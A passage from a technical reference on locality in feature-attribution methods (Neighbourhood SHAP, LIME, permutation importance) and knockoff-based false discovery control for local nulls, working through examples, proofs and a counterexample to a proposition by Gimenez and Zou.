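With the exponential kernel, Neighbourhood SHAP is only approximately local, and how good the approximation is depends on the model. If the output is a probability, a change to the model outside the box can move a score by at most twice the largest share of weight that falls outside the box for any set S. If the output is unbounded, there is no such limit, because a large enough change far away can offset even a very small weight.

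Replacing the exponential kernel with one that is zero beyond distance r looks like an easy repair, but the formula above measures distance only over the absent features. Consider the input (1, 2), where the output is x₁, with r = 1 and equal weights up to the cut-off. To compute v({2}), the method averages x₁ over all rows with x₁ between 0 and 2, whatever their x₂. This gives v({2}) = 0.72. With v(∅) = 0.72 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1, feature 1 scores

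½(1 − 0.72) + ½(1 − 0.72) = 0.28.

Now move every row with a negative x₂ to the point (1.9, −50). The box around (1, 2) contains exactly the same rows as before. But the moved rows all have x₁ within 1 of the input's value, so they enter the average for v({2}) and raise it to 1.52. Feature 1's score becomes

½(1 − 0.72) + ½(1 − 1.52) = −0.12.

Rows more than 50 units away have reversed its sign.

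One formula in the paper's supplement measures distance over all the features instead. The moved rows then have weight zero, and the score stays at 0.28. The formal definition is slightly stricter, because it counts only cases whose knockoff copies also lie in the box. Neighbourhood SHAP is exactly r-local when the kernel is zero beyond r and the distance covers every feature and every copy.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP scores of inputs near x. This can make the scores more stable when a feature is measured with error, but it does not make them local, because each score is still computed by comparing an input with the whole population. Wherever the switch is off, the ordinary score of feature 1 is x₁/4, so averaging over inputs close to (1, −2) again gives a positive number.

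Experiments from 2021 show how using a nearby reference population, as Neighbourhood SHAP does, changes feature scores. One test model returns 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, SHAP and LIME gave feature 1 a score of constant size on each side of the boundary at x₁ = 0, regardless of the input's distance from it. Under Neighbourhood SHAP, the score shrank as the input moved away from the boundary.

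Another model returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. All three features are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The scores at the input (1.001, 1.001, 1.001) were as follows.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 |
| SHAP | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP (σ = 0.5) | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

Across the whole population, x₃ varies from −2 to 2, so knowing that it is close to 1 makes a big difference. Among nearby inputs, x₃ is always fairly close to 1, while x₁ and x₂ are just above the threshold where the output drops to 0, so the three neighbourhood scores are much closer together.

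On the Boston housing data, the researchers explained the predicted price of a home in an area where 18.76 per cent of residents were classed as "lower status" in the dataset. SHAP gave this percentage a negative score, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a positive one. The correlation between the percentage and price is −0.76 across all homes, but 0.15 among homes within one percentage point of this one. As with the bicycle rentals, the local correlation is weak.

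Locality also affected robustness to a deliberate attack. When SHAP mixes an input's values with those of distant rows, many of the resulting points look unlike any real case. A dishonest developer can train a detector for such points and build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on artificial ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reproduced this attack on the COMPAS reoffending data. Their model used only race for cases that looked real and an irrelevant column for the others. For ten randomly chosen people, ordinary SHAP gave part of the credit to the irrelevant column. Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5 gave that column almost none and gave race a larger share. Detectors trained to recognise the points that Neighbourhood SHAP generates performed worse at smaller bandwidths. This suggests that the defence can work even when the attacker prepares for it, though ten people and one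 dataset are a small test.

A smaller bandwidth also improved accuracy near the input. The researchers used the scores to predict an XGBoost model's output at slightly altered inputs, on four datasets and over 400 runs. The smaller bandwidth gave significantly lower errors in small neighbourhoods, especially when there were few features. They attribute this effect of feature count to the difficulty of measuring distance meaningfully in many dimensions. However, small bandwidths also make the scores more variable where data are sparse.

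### Regression inside the box

Gimenez and Zou's algorithm passes the test because it discards every row outside the box before computing scores. It can then fit a linear or logistic regression to the remaining rows, with all 2d columns as predictors, and use the absolute values of the coefficients as the scores.

With r = 1 in the running example, every coefficient at (1, −2) is 0 because the output is 0 throughout the box. At (1, 2), feature 1 scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At (1, −0.5), about 31 per cent of the rows in the box have the switch on, and feature 1 scores 0.31. Changing the model to 100x₁ would raise this score to 31, which the locality requirement allows here.

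Any other swap-equivariant method that uses only the rows in the box can replace the regression. Gimenez and Zou also allow a different method at each location, so an analyst might use logistic regression where it is known to fit well and the drop in a classifier's accuracy elsewhere. The analyst still has to choose r.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues are sceptical of local linear fits. A straight line may describe the model badly even close to the input, and in their experiments its coefficients varied more than Neighbourhood SHAP scores did. In the test model with 2x₂² and −x₂², at inputs with x₂ = 2 and x₁ between −0.4 and 0, feature 2's contribution is negative, but a distance-weighted linear fit gave it a positive score because the fit included points from across the boundary. A box that straddles the boundary would have the same problem.

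This is a good reason not to read the coefficients as a description of the model. It matters less for selecting features, because Gimenez and Zou compare each feature's score with its copy's score. A badly fitting regression may miss real effects, but it does not undermine control of the false discovery rate.

The verdicts below are for a fixed model, unless marked otherwise in the table, and for a single radius r that must work at every input.

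| Method | Where distant data or distant model behaviour enter | r-local for some finite r? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with a population baseline | All reference rows count equally | No |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients with one fixed baseline | The model's output at or on the way to the baseline | No |
| LIME | The kernel is positive everywhere, and the population's mean and spread determine the sampling | No |
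| Local Surrogate | The search for the nearest change of class | No |
| LEMON, HF-LIME | Nowhere, if the scaling and the ball are fixed and data cover the ball | Yes, for r at least the ball's radius |
| Smoothed SHAP | Each averaged score uses the whole population | No |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, exponential kernel | Small weights on distant rows | Only approximately |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, kernel zero beyond r, distance over absent features | Rows that are close in the absent features only | No |
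| Neighbourhood SHAP, kernel zero beyond r, distance over all features and copies | Nowhere | Yes |
| Gradient of a network | Through training, if the network is a tool for learning about the world | Yes for a fixed network, otherwise no |
| Regression fitted inside the box | Nowhere | Yes |

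## Swapping features without changing the data distribution

A common way to measure a feature's importance is to corrupt its values and measure how much the model's error grows. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, does this by shuffling one column among the rows and leaving the other columns unchanged. The score is the model's average error after the shuffle minus its average error before. In the running example, with squared error, shuffling x₁ raises the error from 0 to 1, and shuffling x₂ raises it from 0 to 1/2. Both increases are twice those in the leave-one-out calculation, because the model relies on a wrong value instead of falling back on the average.

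### Why shuffling a column can mislead

The features in the running example are independent, so a shuffled row looks like any other row. When features are correlated, shuffling can produce rows that describe impossible cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contains nothing like these rows, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

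This can make a null feature look important. Suppose we add a feature x₃ to the running example, equal to x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the trained model returns x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₃) when the switch is on. Feature 3 is null because it adds no information about the outcome once x₁ is known. On real rows the extra term is tiny, and the mean squared error is 0.005. Shuffling x₃ removes its correlation with x₁ and raises the error to about 100. If the analyst instead replaces x₃ with x₁ plus fresh noise, the error stays at 0.005 and feature 3 scores 0.

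Borgonovo and colleagues found the same effect in the Boston housing data, using a linear regression with interaction terms. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every home would give an error of only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. SHAP, which also mixes values from different rows, gave the property-tax rate a score of 448 for a home with a predicted price of 6 (in thousands of dollars). One prediction behind that score was a price of −1,000. The random forest was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and cannot predict a price outside their range.

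Their restricted shuffle predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. They first transform every column to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) proves that the version without this transformation approaches the correct distribution as the data grow, provided that each feature is some function of the others plus independent noise and the analyst's regression learns that function.

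They also prove that, under mild conditions, the score of a null feature tends to zero if either the model or the replacement values are right, a property they call double robustness. The model with the 10(x₁ − x₃) term is badly wrong away from the data, but correct replacement values still give feature 3 a score of 0. If the model ignored x₃, any replacement values would give that score. Leave-one-out scores don't have this property because they compare two fitted models whose errors need not cancel.

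In a finite sample, though, the scores of null features scatter around zero, and with thousands of features, some of these scores will be large by chance. The analyst needs to know how large a score chance alone can produce.

### Knockoff copies

Knockoff copies provide this comparison by giving every feature a synthetic rival. Gimenez and Zou take over the definition of Candès and colleagues, which has two conditions:

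- **Exchangeability:** (X, X̃)_swap(S) has the same distribution as (X, X̃), for every set S of features.
- **Independence from the outcome given the features:** X̃ ⊥ Y | X.

The second condition holds automatically, since the analyst never uses the outcome to make the copies. Exchangeability is harder to achieve. Take two normal features with a correlation of 0.8. After a swap of feature 1 alone, X̃₁ takes the place of X₁, so its correlation with X₂ must also be 0.8. An analyst who makes copies by shuffling whole rows gets a correlation of 0.8 between X̃₁ and X̃₂, but of 0 between X̃₁ and X₂. Drawing each copy separately, given the other real feature, corrects this but leaves the two copies with a correlation of only 0.8³, or 0.512, so they have to be drawn jointly.

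For normal features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is an explicit recipe. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses it in the form

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹D) + E,

where X is a row of feature values, I is the identity matrix, D is a diagonal matrix and E is normal noise with covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D. Larger entries in D make each copy less like its original, but the recipe works only if the noise covariance is a valid one, which limits how large they can be. If two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.8 and D has equal entries, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.6 with its original. If the features have a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 0.98.

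Copies of nearly collinear features are therefore hard to tell from the originals, which makes real effects harder to detect. In the extreme case, X̃ = X satisfies both conditions. No feature can then score higher than its copy, so the procedure selects nothing and never makes a false discovery.

### The knockoff filter

The analyst computes a score Tⱼ for each feature and T̃ⱼ for its copy, using any swap-equivariant method, and takes the difference

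Wⱼ = Tⱼ − T̃ⱼ.

A large positive W is evidence that the feature matters, while a null feature's W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues show that swapping a null feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of features, copies and outcome unchanged, so the swapped dataset was just as likely as the original. The swap changes Wⱼ to −Wⱼ by swap equivariance, so these two values are equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null features swapped together, so given the sizes of all the W's, the signs of the null ones are independent fair coin flips.

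This makes it possible to estimate how many false discoveries lie above a threshold t. About as many null features have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t. We do not know which features are null, but the total number with W ≤ −t is at least as large as the number of null ones there. For a target rate q, the filter selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where

τ = min { t > 0 : (1 + #{j : Wⱼ ≤ −t}) / #{j : Wⱼ ≥ t} ≤ q }.

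The added 1 makes the guarantee hold exactly in finite samples, at the price of a minimum size for any selection.

Suppose 14 features have W values of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5, 4, −3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, −1.5, −1 and 0.5, and q is 0.2. We only need to try the absolute values of these numbers as thresholds.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio | At most 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
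| 4 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4/10 = 0.40 | No |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 | No |

The threshold is 2, and the filter selects ten features. The failure at t = 3 doesn't change this, because the rule takes the smallest threshold that works.

Enkhbayar applied the filter to a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each usually inactive. Of the 512 most active features in one layer, the filter selected 129 as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews, with q = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less. Enkhbayar suggests that the features with the most negative values capture misleading patterns, but a simpler explanation is that they are null features, which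 in theory should produce some large negative values by chance. The 10% limit applies to the average over samples, so it does not justify the paper's statement that researchers can report "at most 10%" of these 129 features to be false.

The filter's assumptions are all about the distribution of the features, which the analyst needs to know to generate the copies. It assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features.

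### Swaps that vary with the input

Neither feature of the running example is null, so we cannot use the argument above to swap either of them. But feature 1 has no effect where the switch is off, so swapping it with its copy there should not change the data distribution. Gimenez and Zou use this by letting the choice of which features to swap depend on the input.

For them, a swap is a map σ that assigns a set of features σ(x) to each input x. In a row with features x, every feature in σ(x) changes places with its copy. The map is a *local swap* if, for any two inputs x and z,

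x and z agree on all features outside σ(x) implies σ(x) = σ(z).

In a local swap, changing the values of the features to be swapped must not change the decision to swap them. The rule "swap feature 1 when x₂ is negative" is a local swap because the decision depends only on x₂, which stays in place. The rule "swap feature 1 when x₁ is positive" is not a local swap because the decision depends on x₁, the value being swapped.

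Their Proposition 5.1 makes two claims about a local swap σ:

1. If X̃ is a knockoff copy of X, then (X, X̃)_swap(σ) has the same distribution as (X, X̃).
2. If every feature in σ(x) is also a local null at x, for every x, then the joint law of features, copies and outcome stays the same too.

In the running example, swapping feature 1 when x₂ is negative satisfies both conditions, because the output in those rows is 0 whatever the value of x₁. If we also swapped feature 1 in the other rows, the distribution of the features and copies would stay the same, but the output would equal the copy instead of the feature.

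A one-feature example shows why the swap has to be local. Let X and X̃ be independent standard normal variables, and swap them only when X is positive. If X is negative, it stays the same. If X is positive, X̃ replaces it and is positive half the time. The new X is therefore positive with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the new X̃ is positive with probability 3/4. The distribution changes because the rule can replace a positive X with a negative value but never the reverse.

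To prove the proposition, Gimenez and Zou split σ into d smaller swaps, where the ith either exchanges feature i with its copy or does nothing. They show that each of these is a local swap, and that doing them one after another gives the same result as doing them together, since no exchange alters the decisions about the remaining features.

We then need to consider only one of these, say the swap of feature 1. With all the other features and copies held fixed, the decision whether to swap is fixed too, because it cannot depend on x₁. Either nothing changes or X₁ and X̃₁ change places, and by exchangeability the pair has the same distribution in either order. This proves the first claim. For the second, the outcome's distribution given features and copies does not depend on the copies, by the second knockoff condition, or on x₁, because feature 1 is a local null. Swapping the pair therefore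 leaves the outcome's conditional distribution unchanged.

Letting σ(x) contain every local null at x does not always give a local swap. Suppose the outcome is 1 when x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0), each feature is a local null because the other is too low for the outcome to be 1. If a row has features (0, 0) and copies (2, 2), swapping both features moves it to (2, 2) with an outcome of 0, but real rows at (2, 2) have an outcome of 1.

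Gimenez and Zou state in an earlier proposition that the set of local nulls stays the same when the values of those features change. This example contradicts it, since feature 2 is a local null at (0, 0) but not at (2, 0). Proposition 5.1 still holds because it assumes a local swap. The problem also does not arise for rows whose features and copies both lie in the box of radius 1 around (0, 0), because swapping both features keeps such a row in the box, where the outcome is always 0.

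Proposition 5.1 concerns only the data, and whether the scores follow such a swap depends on their locality.

### Swapping two features with each other

A knockoff swap exchanges a feature with its own synthetic copy, for example income with synthetic income. Exchanging two real features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, leaves the distribution unchanged only if the two are statistically interchangeable in the population.

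Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this second kind of exchange to study rankings of correlated features. They consider models produced by repeated training with different random seeds, and they want a ranking that is faithful (it places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance), stable (it is the same for every retrained model), and complete (it orders every pair of features).

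No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models disagree about which of two features is more important. Suppose one model gives more importance to j and another gives more to k. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

Such disagreements come from symmetry. If features j and k play identical roles in the population, swapping the two inputs in any model that relies more on j produces a model with the same expected error that relies more on k. Training favours neither model, so the two orders are about equally likely. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of such pairs flipped in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the importance scores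 over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties.

The paper's subtitle, which says that no such ranking exists "under collinearity", is broader than the theorem. If the outcome is x₁ and another feature has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, x₁ will rank higher in all well-trained models. The paper also claims that ordinary training on correlated features always produces models with conflicting rankings, but this depends on an argument that Caraker and colleagues call informal. Their result concerns global rankings across retrained models, so it does not limit what we can learn from a score about one fixed model at one input.

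The knockoff filter compares each feature with its own copy, so it does not have to rank two similar features against each other. However, when two features are almost identical, so are their copies, and all four scores tend to be close. The filter may then select neither feature, even if the pair as a whole has a strong effect.

### When the copies are imperfect

The method's main weakness is that exact exchangeability requires the true distribution of the features, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, say that error control "hinges heavily on the approximation accuracy" of this estimate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite evidence that the usual Gaussian methods perform poorly in practice because covariances are hard to estimate.

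If the copies are invalid, a null feature and its copy may not be equally likely to score higher. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, a null feature has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and the score is the absolute correlation with the outcome. A valid copy of the null feature also has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, so each is equally likely to score higher. A copy made by shuffling whole rows has no correlation with x₁, so the null feature scores higher in practically every sample, and more data make this more certain.

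Smaller errors raise the false discovery rate less. If null features score higher than their copies 60 per cent of the time, there are about three null features above the threshold for every two below its negative. The filter assumes equal numbers, so with a target of 0.2 the actual false discovery rate could reach about 0.3. If null features score higher 75 per cent of the time, it could reach about 0.6.

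The analyst can test exchangeability without looking at the outcome, either by swapping a feature with its copy and comparing means and correlations before and after, or by training a classifier to distinguish swapped rows from unswapped ones. If the classifier does better than chance on new rows, the copies are not exchangeable. Exchangeability must hold for every set of features, but it is enough to test each feature on its own, because any larger swap is a series of single ones. With 10 features, that means 10 tests instead of 1,023. Passing them does not prove that the copies are valid, since the difference may go undetected with a weak classifier or a small sample.

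The failure is sometimes obvious. In Enkhbayar's study, the feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2 per cent of inputs and zero on nearly all the others. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, so anyone could tell that feature from its copy by counting zeros. The formal guarantee therefore no longer covers the selection, although the selection may still be correct.

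In the Boston housing study, Borgonovo and colleagues also replaced a feature with its knockoff copy after transforming each column to a normal distribution. They prove that the copies are valid if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the transformed columns are jointly normal. If the model also predicts perfectly, they expect this method and the restricted shuffle to give equal scores. The zoning feature scored 54 with the knockoff copy and 0.72 with the restricted shuffle. A gap that large suggests that at least one of these conditions fails badly on this dataset.

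Local analysis adds a further risk, because copies can look right overall but be wrong in one region. Suppose x₁ and a null feature x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 when x₂ is positive and −0.8 when x₂ is negative. Over the whole population their correlation is 0, so they are independent under a fitted normal distribution, and the copies are generated as if this were true. Comparing overall correlations would not reveal the error. But among rows where x₂ is positive, x₃ is strongly correlated with the outcome x₁ and its copy is not, so x₃ will look important. An analyst making claims about a region should also test the copies there, which takes more data than a test on the full sample.

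Wen and colleagues replace a feature with a constant, such as its mean, and measure how much worse the model predicts, so they don't need to estimate the distribution of the features. They measure the error before the replacement on one half of the data and the error after it on the other half, which makes the scores of null features roughly symmetric around zero. They draw a new random split for each feature, because with a common split the scores of null features would be almost identical and have the same sign. A threshold similar to the knockoff one then controls the false discovery rate, though only in the limit of large samples.

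Their method depends more heavily on the model. In the earlier example with the 10(x₁ − x₃) term, setting x₃ to 0 raises the error from 0.005 to 50, even though feature 3 is null. In their theory, they rule this out by assuming that the trained model converges to the best possible one, which ignores null features.

### Tests at a single input

The methods so far look for features that matter across many rows. The single-input test of Burns and colleagues, called the Interpretability Randomization Test, uses K replacement draws to put a p-value on how extreme the original output is. If the original output is t and m of the draws give an output of at least t, the p-value is

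(1 + m) / (K + 1).

A standard correction for multiple testing, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then decides which features to report.

In the running example at (1, −2), the output is 0 whatever value replaces x₁, so m = K and the p-value is 1. At (1, 2), the output follows x₁ exactly, but about 16 of 100 draws exceed 1, so the p-value is about 0.17. At (3, 2), hardly any draw exceeds 3, so the p-value is close to 0.01. The model uses x₁ the same way at (1, 2) and (3, 2), but the test finds feature 1 important only at (3, 2) because it measures whether the feature's value has an unusual effect, not whether the output depends on the feature.

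Making hundreds of draws per feature is too slow for large models, so Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test. It makes a single draw for each feature, subtracts the new output from the original, and applies the knockoff threshold to the differences. These draws are valid knockoff copies only if the features are independent, and the proof of error control requires the differences to be independent.

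For a collection of inputs with up to N features each, they prove a weaker bound of N times the target rate. In their test on 1,000 film reviews, with a target rate of 0.15 and an average of about 96 words per review, that bound is above 14, which is uninformative because a proportion cannot exceed 1.

In simulations, the one-shot test controlled false discoveries better than its theoretical guarantee. With a target of 0.2, its false discovery rate was at most 0.212. But when the features were correlated and the model responded only to thresholds, the test found no more than 2.5 per cent of the important features.

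Poor replacement values cause false discoveries here too. Burns and colleagues used an image generator to replace a patch of empty sky in a photograph of an airship. The replacement looked unrealistic, and the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, enough for the test to select the patch as important. Replacing the airship itself lowered the probability to 0.052. A person can look at the filled-in picture and discount the result, but a bad replacement value in a table of gene measurements would be much harder to notice.

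## How locality carries a swap from the data to the scores

Proposition 5.1 shows that a local swap leaves the data distribution unchanged if it exchanges only local nulls. The knockoff filter also requires a null feature and its copy to be equally likely to have the higher score at a given input z.

Swap equivariance alone does not establish how a local swap affects the scores. It covers only swaps that exchange the same features in every row, whereas a local swap may exchange feature 1 in some rows but not others. But an r-local score at z depends only on rows near z, and in those rows the two kinds of swap may exchange exactly the same features.

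### A swap that does the same thing throughout the box

For a local swap σ and a radius r, Gimenez and Zou write Aʳ for the set of inputs z at which σ picks the same features everywhere in the box B(z, r). Their Proposition 5.2 is that if the scores Φ are r-local and z lies in Aʳ, then

Φ(μ_swap(σ))(z) = [Φ(μ)(z)]_swap(σ(z)).

The swap on the left acts on the data and may vary from row to row. On the right, it acts on the 2d scores at z, exchanging the scores of exactly those features that σ exchanges around z.

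In the running example with r = 1, under the rule "swap feature 1 when x₂ is negative", the input (1, −2) is in Aʳ because x₂ runs from −3 to −1 in its box, so the rule picks feature 1 throughout. The input (1, 2) is also in Aʳ, because the rule picks nothing anywhere in its box. The input (1, −0.5) is not in Aʳ, because its box extends to x₂ = 0.5, where the rule picks nothing, so the proposition does not apply to it.

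The proof compares the varying swap with a fixed one. Let S = σ(z).

1. Exchange the features in S in every row. By swap equivariance, Φ(μ_swap(S)) = [Φ(μ)]_swap(S) at every input, and so at z.
2. Compare μ_swap(S) with μ_swap(σ) on the region B(z, r) × B(z, r) × ℝ, which contains the cases whose features and copies both lie in the box. Take any row that is in this region after either swap. A swap only trades xⱼ for x̃ⱼ, and both values are now within r of zⱼ, so both were within r of it before. The row's original features were therefore in the box, where σ picks S. The two swaps treat this row identically, and the two laws agree on the region.
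3. By r-locality, two laws that agree on the region give the same scores at z. The scores under μ_swap(σ) are therefore those of step 1.

Gimenez and Zou prove step 2 by undoing the swap, which works because a local swap applied twice restores the original row. The argument above requires only that σ be constant on the box, not that it be a local swap. The local-swap condition matters for Proposition 5.1, where it keeps the data distribution unchanged.

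The proposition also does not require valid copies or null features. At (1, 2), a regression inside the box of radius 1 gives feature 1 a score of 1 and its copy a score of 0. If we swap the two columns in every row with a positive x₂, the scores at (1, 2) become 0 and 1, and the scores at (1, −2) do not change.

### From the swap to fair-coin signs

Now suppose that the copies are valid and that σ exchanges only local nulls. By Proposition 5.1, μ_swap(σ) is the same law as μ, so Proposition 5.2 becomes

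Φ(μ)(z) = [Φ(μ)(z)]_swap(S).

In the full population, swapping the scores of the null features in S with those of their copies does not change the scores at z. Each feature j in S therefore has exactly the same score at z as its copy, Tⱼ(z) = T̃ⱼ(z).

A finite sample breaks the ties at random. Proposition 5.2 holds for any joint law, including the empirical measure. Applying σ to the rows of the sample therefore exchanges the sample scores at z of the features in S. The rows are independent, and each has the same distribution after the swap as before, so the swapped sample has the same distribution as the original. It follows that the differences

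Wⱼ(z) = Tⱼ(z) − T̃ⱼ(z)

keep their joint distribution when those in S all change sign.

The filter also requires the signs to be independent of each other. Gimenez and Zou show this by tossing a coin for each feature in S and swapping only the features whose coins land tails. This is still a local swap of local nulls, so any subset of the signs can flip without changing the joint distribution. Given the sizes of the differences, the signs in S are therefore independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

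Candès and colleagues point out that fair-coin signs are all the filter's guarantee needs. It does not matter how the analyst obtained the scores, so the filter can use the differences at z just as it would use global ones. The result is Gimenez and Zou's Theorem 3.1. Let N(z) be the set of r-local nulls at z, and let Ŝ(z) be the features that the filter selects from the differences Wⱼ(z) with target q. Then

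E[ |Ŝ(z) ∩ N(z)| / max(1, |Ŝ(z)|) ] ≤ q

at each of the chosen points z₁, …, z_L, which must be at least 2r apart.

This bound holds exactly at any sample size. If few rows fall in a box, the scores there are mostly noise, but the signs of the null features are still fair coin flips. Having few rows therefore leads the analyst to miss more discoveries without making more false ones.

Gimenez and Zou say that the theorem controls the false discovery rate "uniformly" over the chosen points. It bounds the largest of the L expected proportions, so the guarantee applies to each point separately. The spacing of 2r keeps any row from counting at two points, but the bound at a single point would hold without it. The bound does not extend to a list that pools the selections from all the points. Suppose ten regions contain no real effects and, in each region, the filter selects something in a fifth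 of samples. If the regions are independent, the pooled list contains a selection in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of samples. Every selection is false, so the false discovery rate is 0.2 in each region but about 0.89 for the pooled list.

### What a global fit does to the signs

We can see what locality contributes by dropping it and keeping everything else. We add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome of the running example and fit one linear regression to the whole population, with X₁, X₂ and their copies as predictors. The coefficient of X₁ is 0.5, as in the earlier straight-line fit, and the other three are 0. Suppose the method reports the absolute values of these coefficients as the scores at every input. This method is swap-equivariant, and the copies are valid.

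At (1, −2), feature 1 is an r-local null for any r up to 2, so it should get the same score as its copy. But feature 1 scores 0.5 and its copy scores 0.

If we exchange feature 1 with its copy in every row where x₂ is negative, the joint law stays the same, so a new fit again gives 0.5 and 0. But by Proposition 5.2, the two scores at (1, −2) should have changed places. The first two steps of the proof still hold, because exchanging feature 1 with its copy in every row would give 0 and 0.5, and the two swapped laws agree on the box. Step 3 fails because the regression also uses the rows in which the switch is on, where the two swaps differ.

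In a sample of 100 rows, the standard error is about 0.09 for the coefficient of X₁ and 0.05 for that of its copy, so the copy almost never scores higher. A larger sample makes this even rarer. W₁ is therefore almost always positive, rather than positive or negative with equal probability.

A regression inside the box of radius 1 uses about 56 of the 10,000 rows, those whose features and copies both lie in the box, and their outcome is pure noise. Both coefficients have an expected value of 0 and a standard error of about 0.03, and each is equally likely to be the larger in absolute value.

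With more features, the global fit produces a list that is almost entirely wrong for the region. Suppose the outcome is the sum of ten independent features when an eleventh, the switch, is positive, and zero otherwise, plus noise. A global regression on a large sample gives each of the ten features a coefficient near 0.5 and each copy a coefficient near 0. With q = 0.2, the filter selects all ten, sometimes together with the switch. This list is correct for the whole population, because all ten features matter somewhere. But at an input where the switch is −2, all ten are r-local nulls, so the local false discovery proportion is at least 10/11.

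The saliency scores of a network trained on the whole population fail at the same step of the proof, for the same reason.

### A gap in the proof

The derivation so far produces fair-coin signs for the features that a local swap exchanges at z. But Theorem 3.1 counts every r-local null in the selection as a false discovery, so the proof needs a local swap that exchanges only local nulls at every input, exchanges the same features throughout the box, and includes every r-local null at z.

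In their appendix, Gimenez and Zou show that any feature their swap exchanges throughout a box is an r-local null there. The theorem needs the converse, that the swap exchanges every r-local null in a box throughout that box. Their result also holds for a rule that never exchanges anything, and such a rule yields no fair coins.

According to their Proposition 2.1, if two inputs x and z agree on every feature that is not a local null at x, then the same features are local nulls at both. If this were true, the rule "exchange every local null" would be a natural example of a local swap. The counterexample in the previous section has a deterministic outcome, which violates the assumption of a positive joint density, so the proposition might still hold under its stated assumptions.

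It does not. (The counterexample below and the repair that follows it are this reference's own and do not come from Gimenez and Zou.) Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let Y be 0 or 1 with

P(Y = 1 | x) = 0.8 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and 0.2 otherwise.

Every combination of features and outcome now has positive density. At (−1, −1), if x₂ is fixed at −1, the probability is 0.2 for every value of x₁. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both features are local nulls. No other features remain on which another input could differ, so by Proposition 2.1 both should be local nulls everywhere. But neither is a local null at (1, 1). For example, if x₂ stays at 1, moving x₁ from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2.

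Gimenez and Zou correctly observe that a local null stays a local null when its own value changes, but their proof mistakenly extends this "to the whole set of nulls". When feature 1 moves from −1 to 1, giving the point (1, −1), feature 1 is still a local null, but feature 2 has become relevant.

The same example shows that choosing a different local swap does not solve the problem. With r = 1, the box around (−1, −1) runs from −2 to 0 in each coordinate, and both features are r-local nulls there. If a rule exchanges both features at (−1, −1), no feature stays in place. The local-swap condition lets its choice of which features to exchange depend only on features that stay in place, so the rule must exchange both features at every input, including (1, 1), where neither is null.

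Global nulls combine more reliably than local ones. When the joint density is positive, an outcome that is independent of X₁ given X₂, and of X₂ given X₁, is independent of the pair. Researchers on graphical models had already met the difficulty with local statements in studying context-specific independence, which holds only when certain variables have particular values. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1996) formally defined it because the graph of a Bayesian network cannot express it. Under another familiar rule, contraction, independence from A, together with independence from B given A, implies independence from A and B jointly. *Markov Properties of Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) notes that this rule can fail for context-specific statements even when all the variables are binary.

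### Swapping only inside the box

Theorem 3.1 is still true, and a direct argument proves it without constructing a local swap for the whole input space. The argument uses the same property of the box as step 2 above. If a row's features and copies both lie in B(z, r), swapping any features with their copies keeps both there, because the jth coordinate of each is within r of zⱼ.

A feature is *irrelevant inside the box* if moving it within the box does not change the distribution of Y given the features, whatever values in the box the other features are fixed at. Let J be the set of all such features at z. Moving several features in J at once within the box also leaves the distribution unchanged, because we can move them one at a time without leaving the box. In the counterexample, we can move from (−2, −2) to (−0.5, −0.5) through (−0.5, −2), and the probability stays at 0.2 throughout.

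For any subset S of J, we swap the features in S with their copies in exactly those rows whose features and copies both lie in the box.

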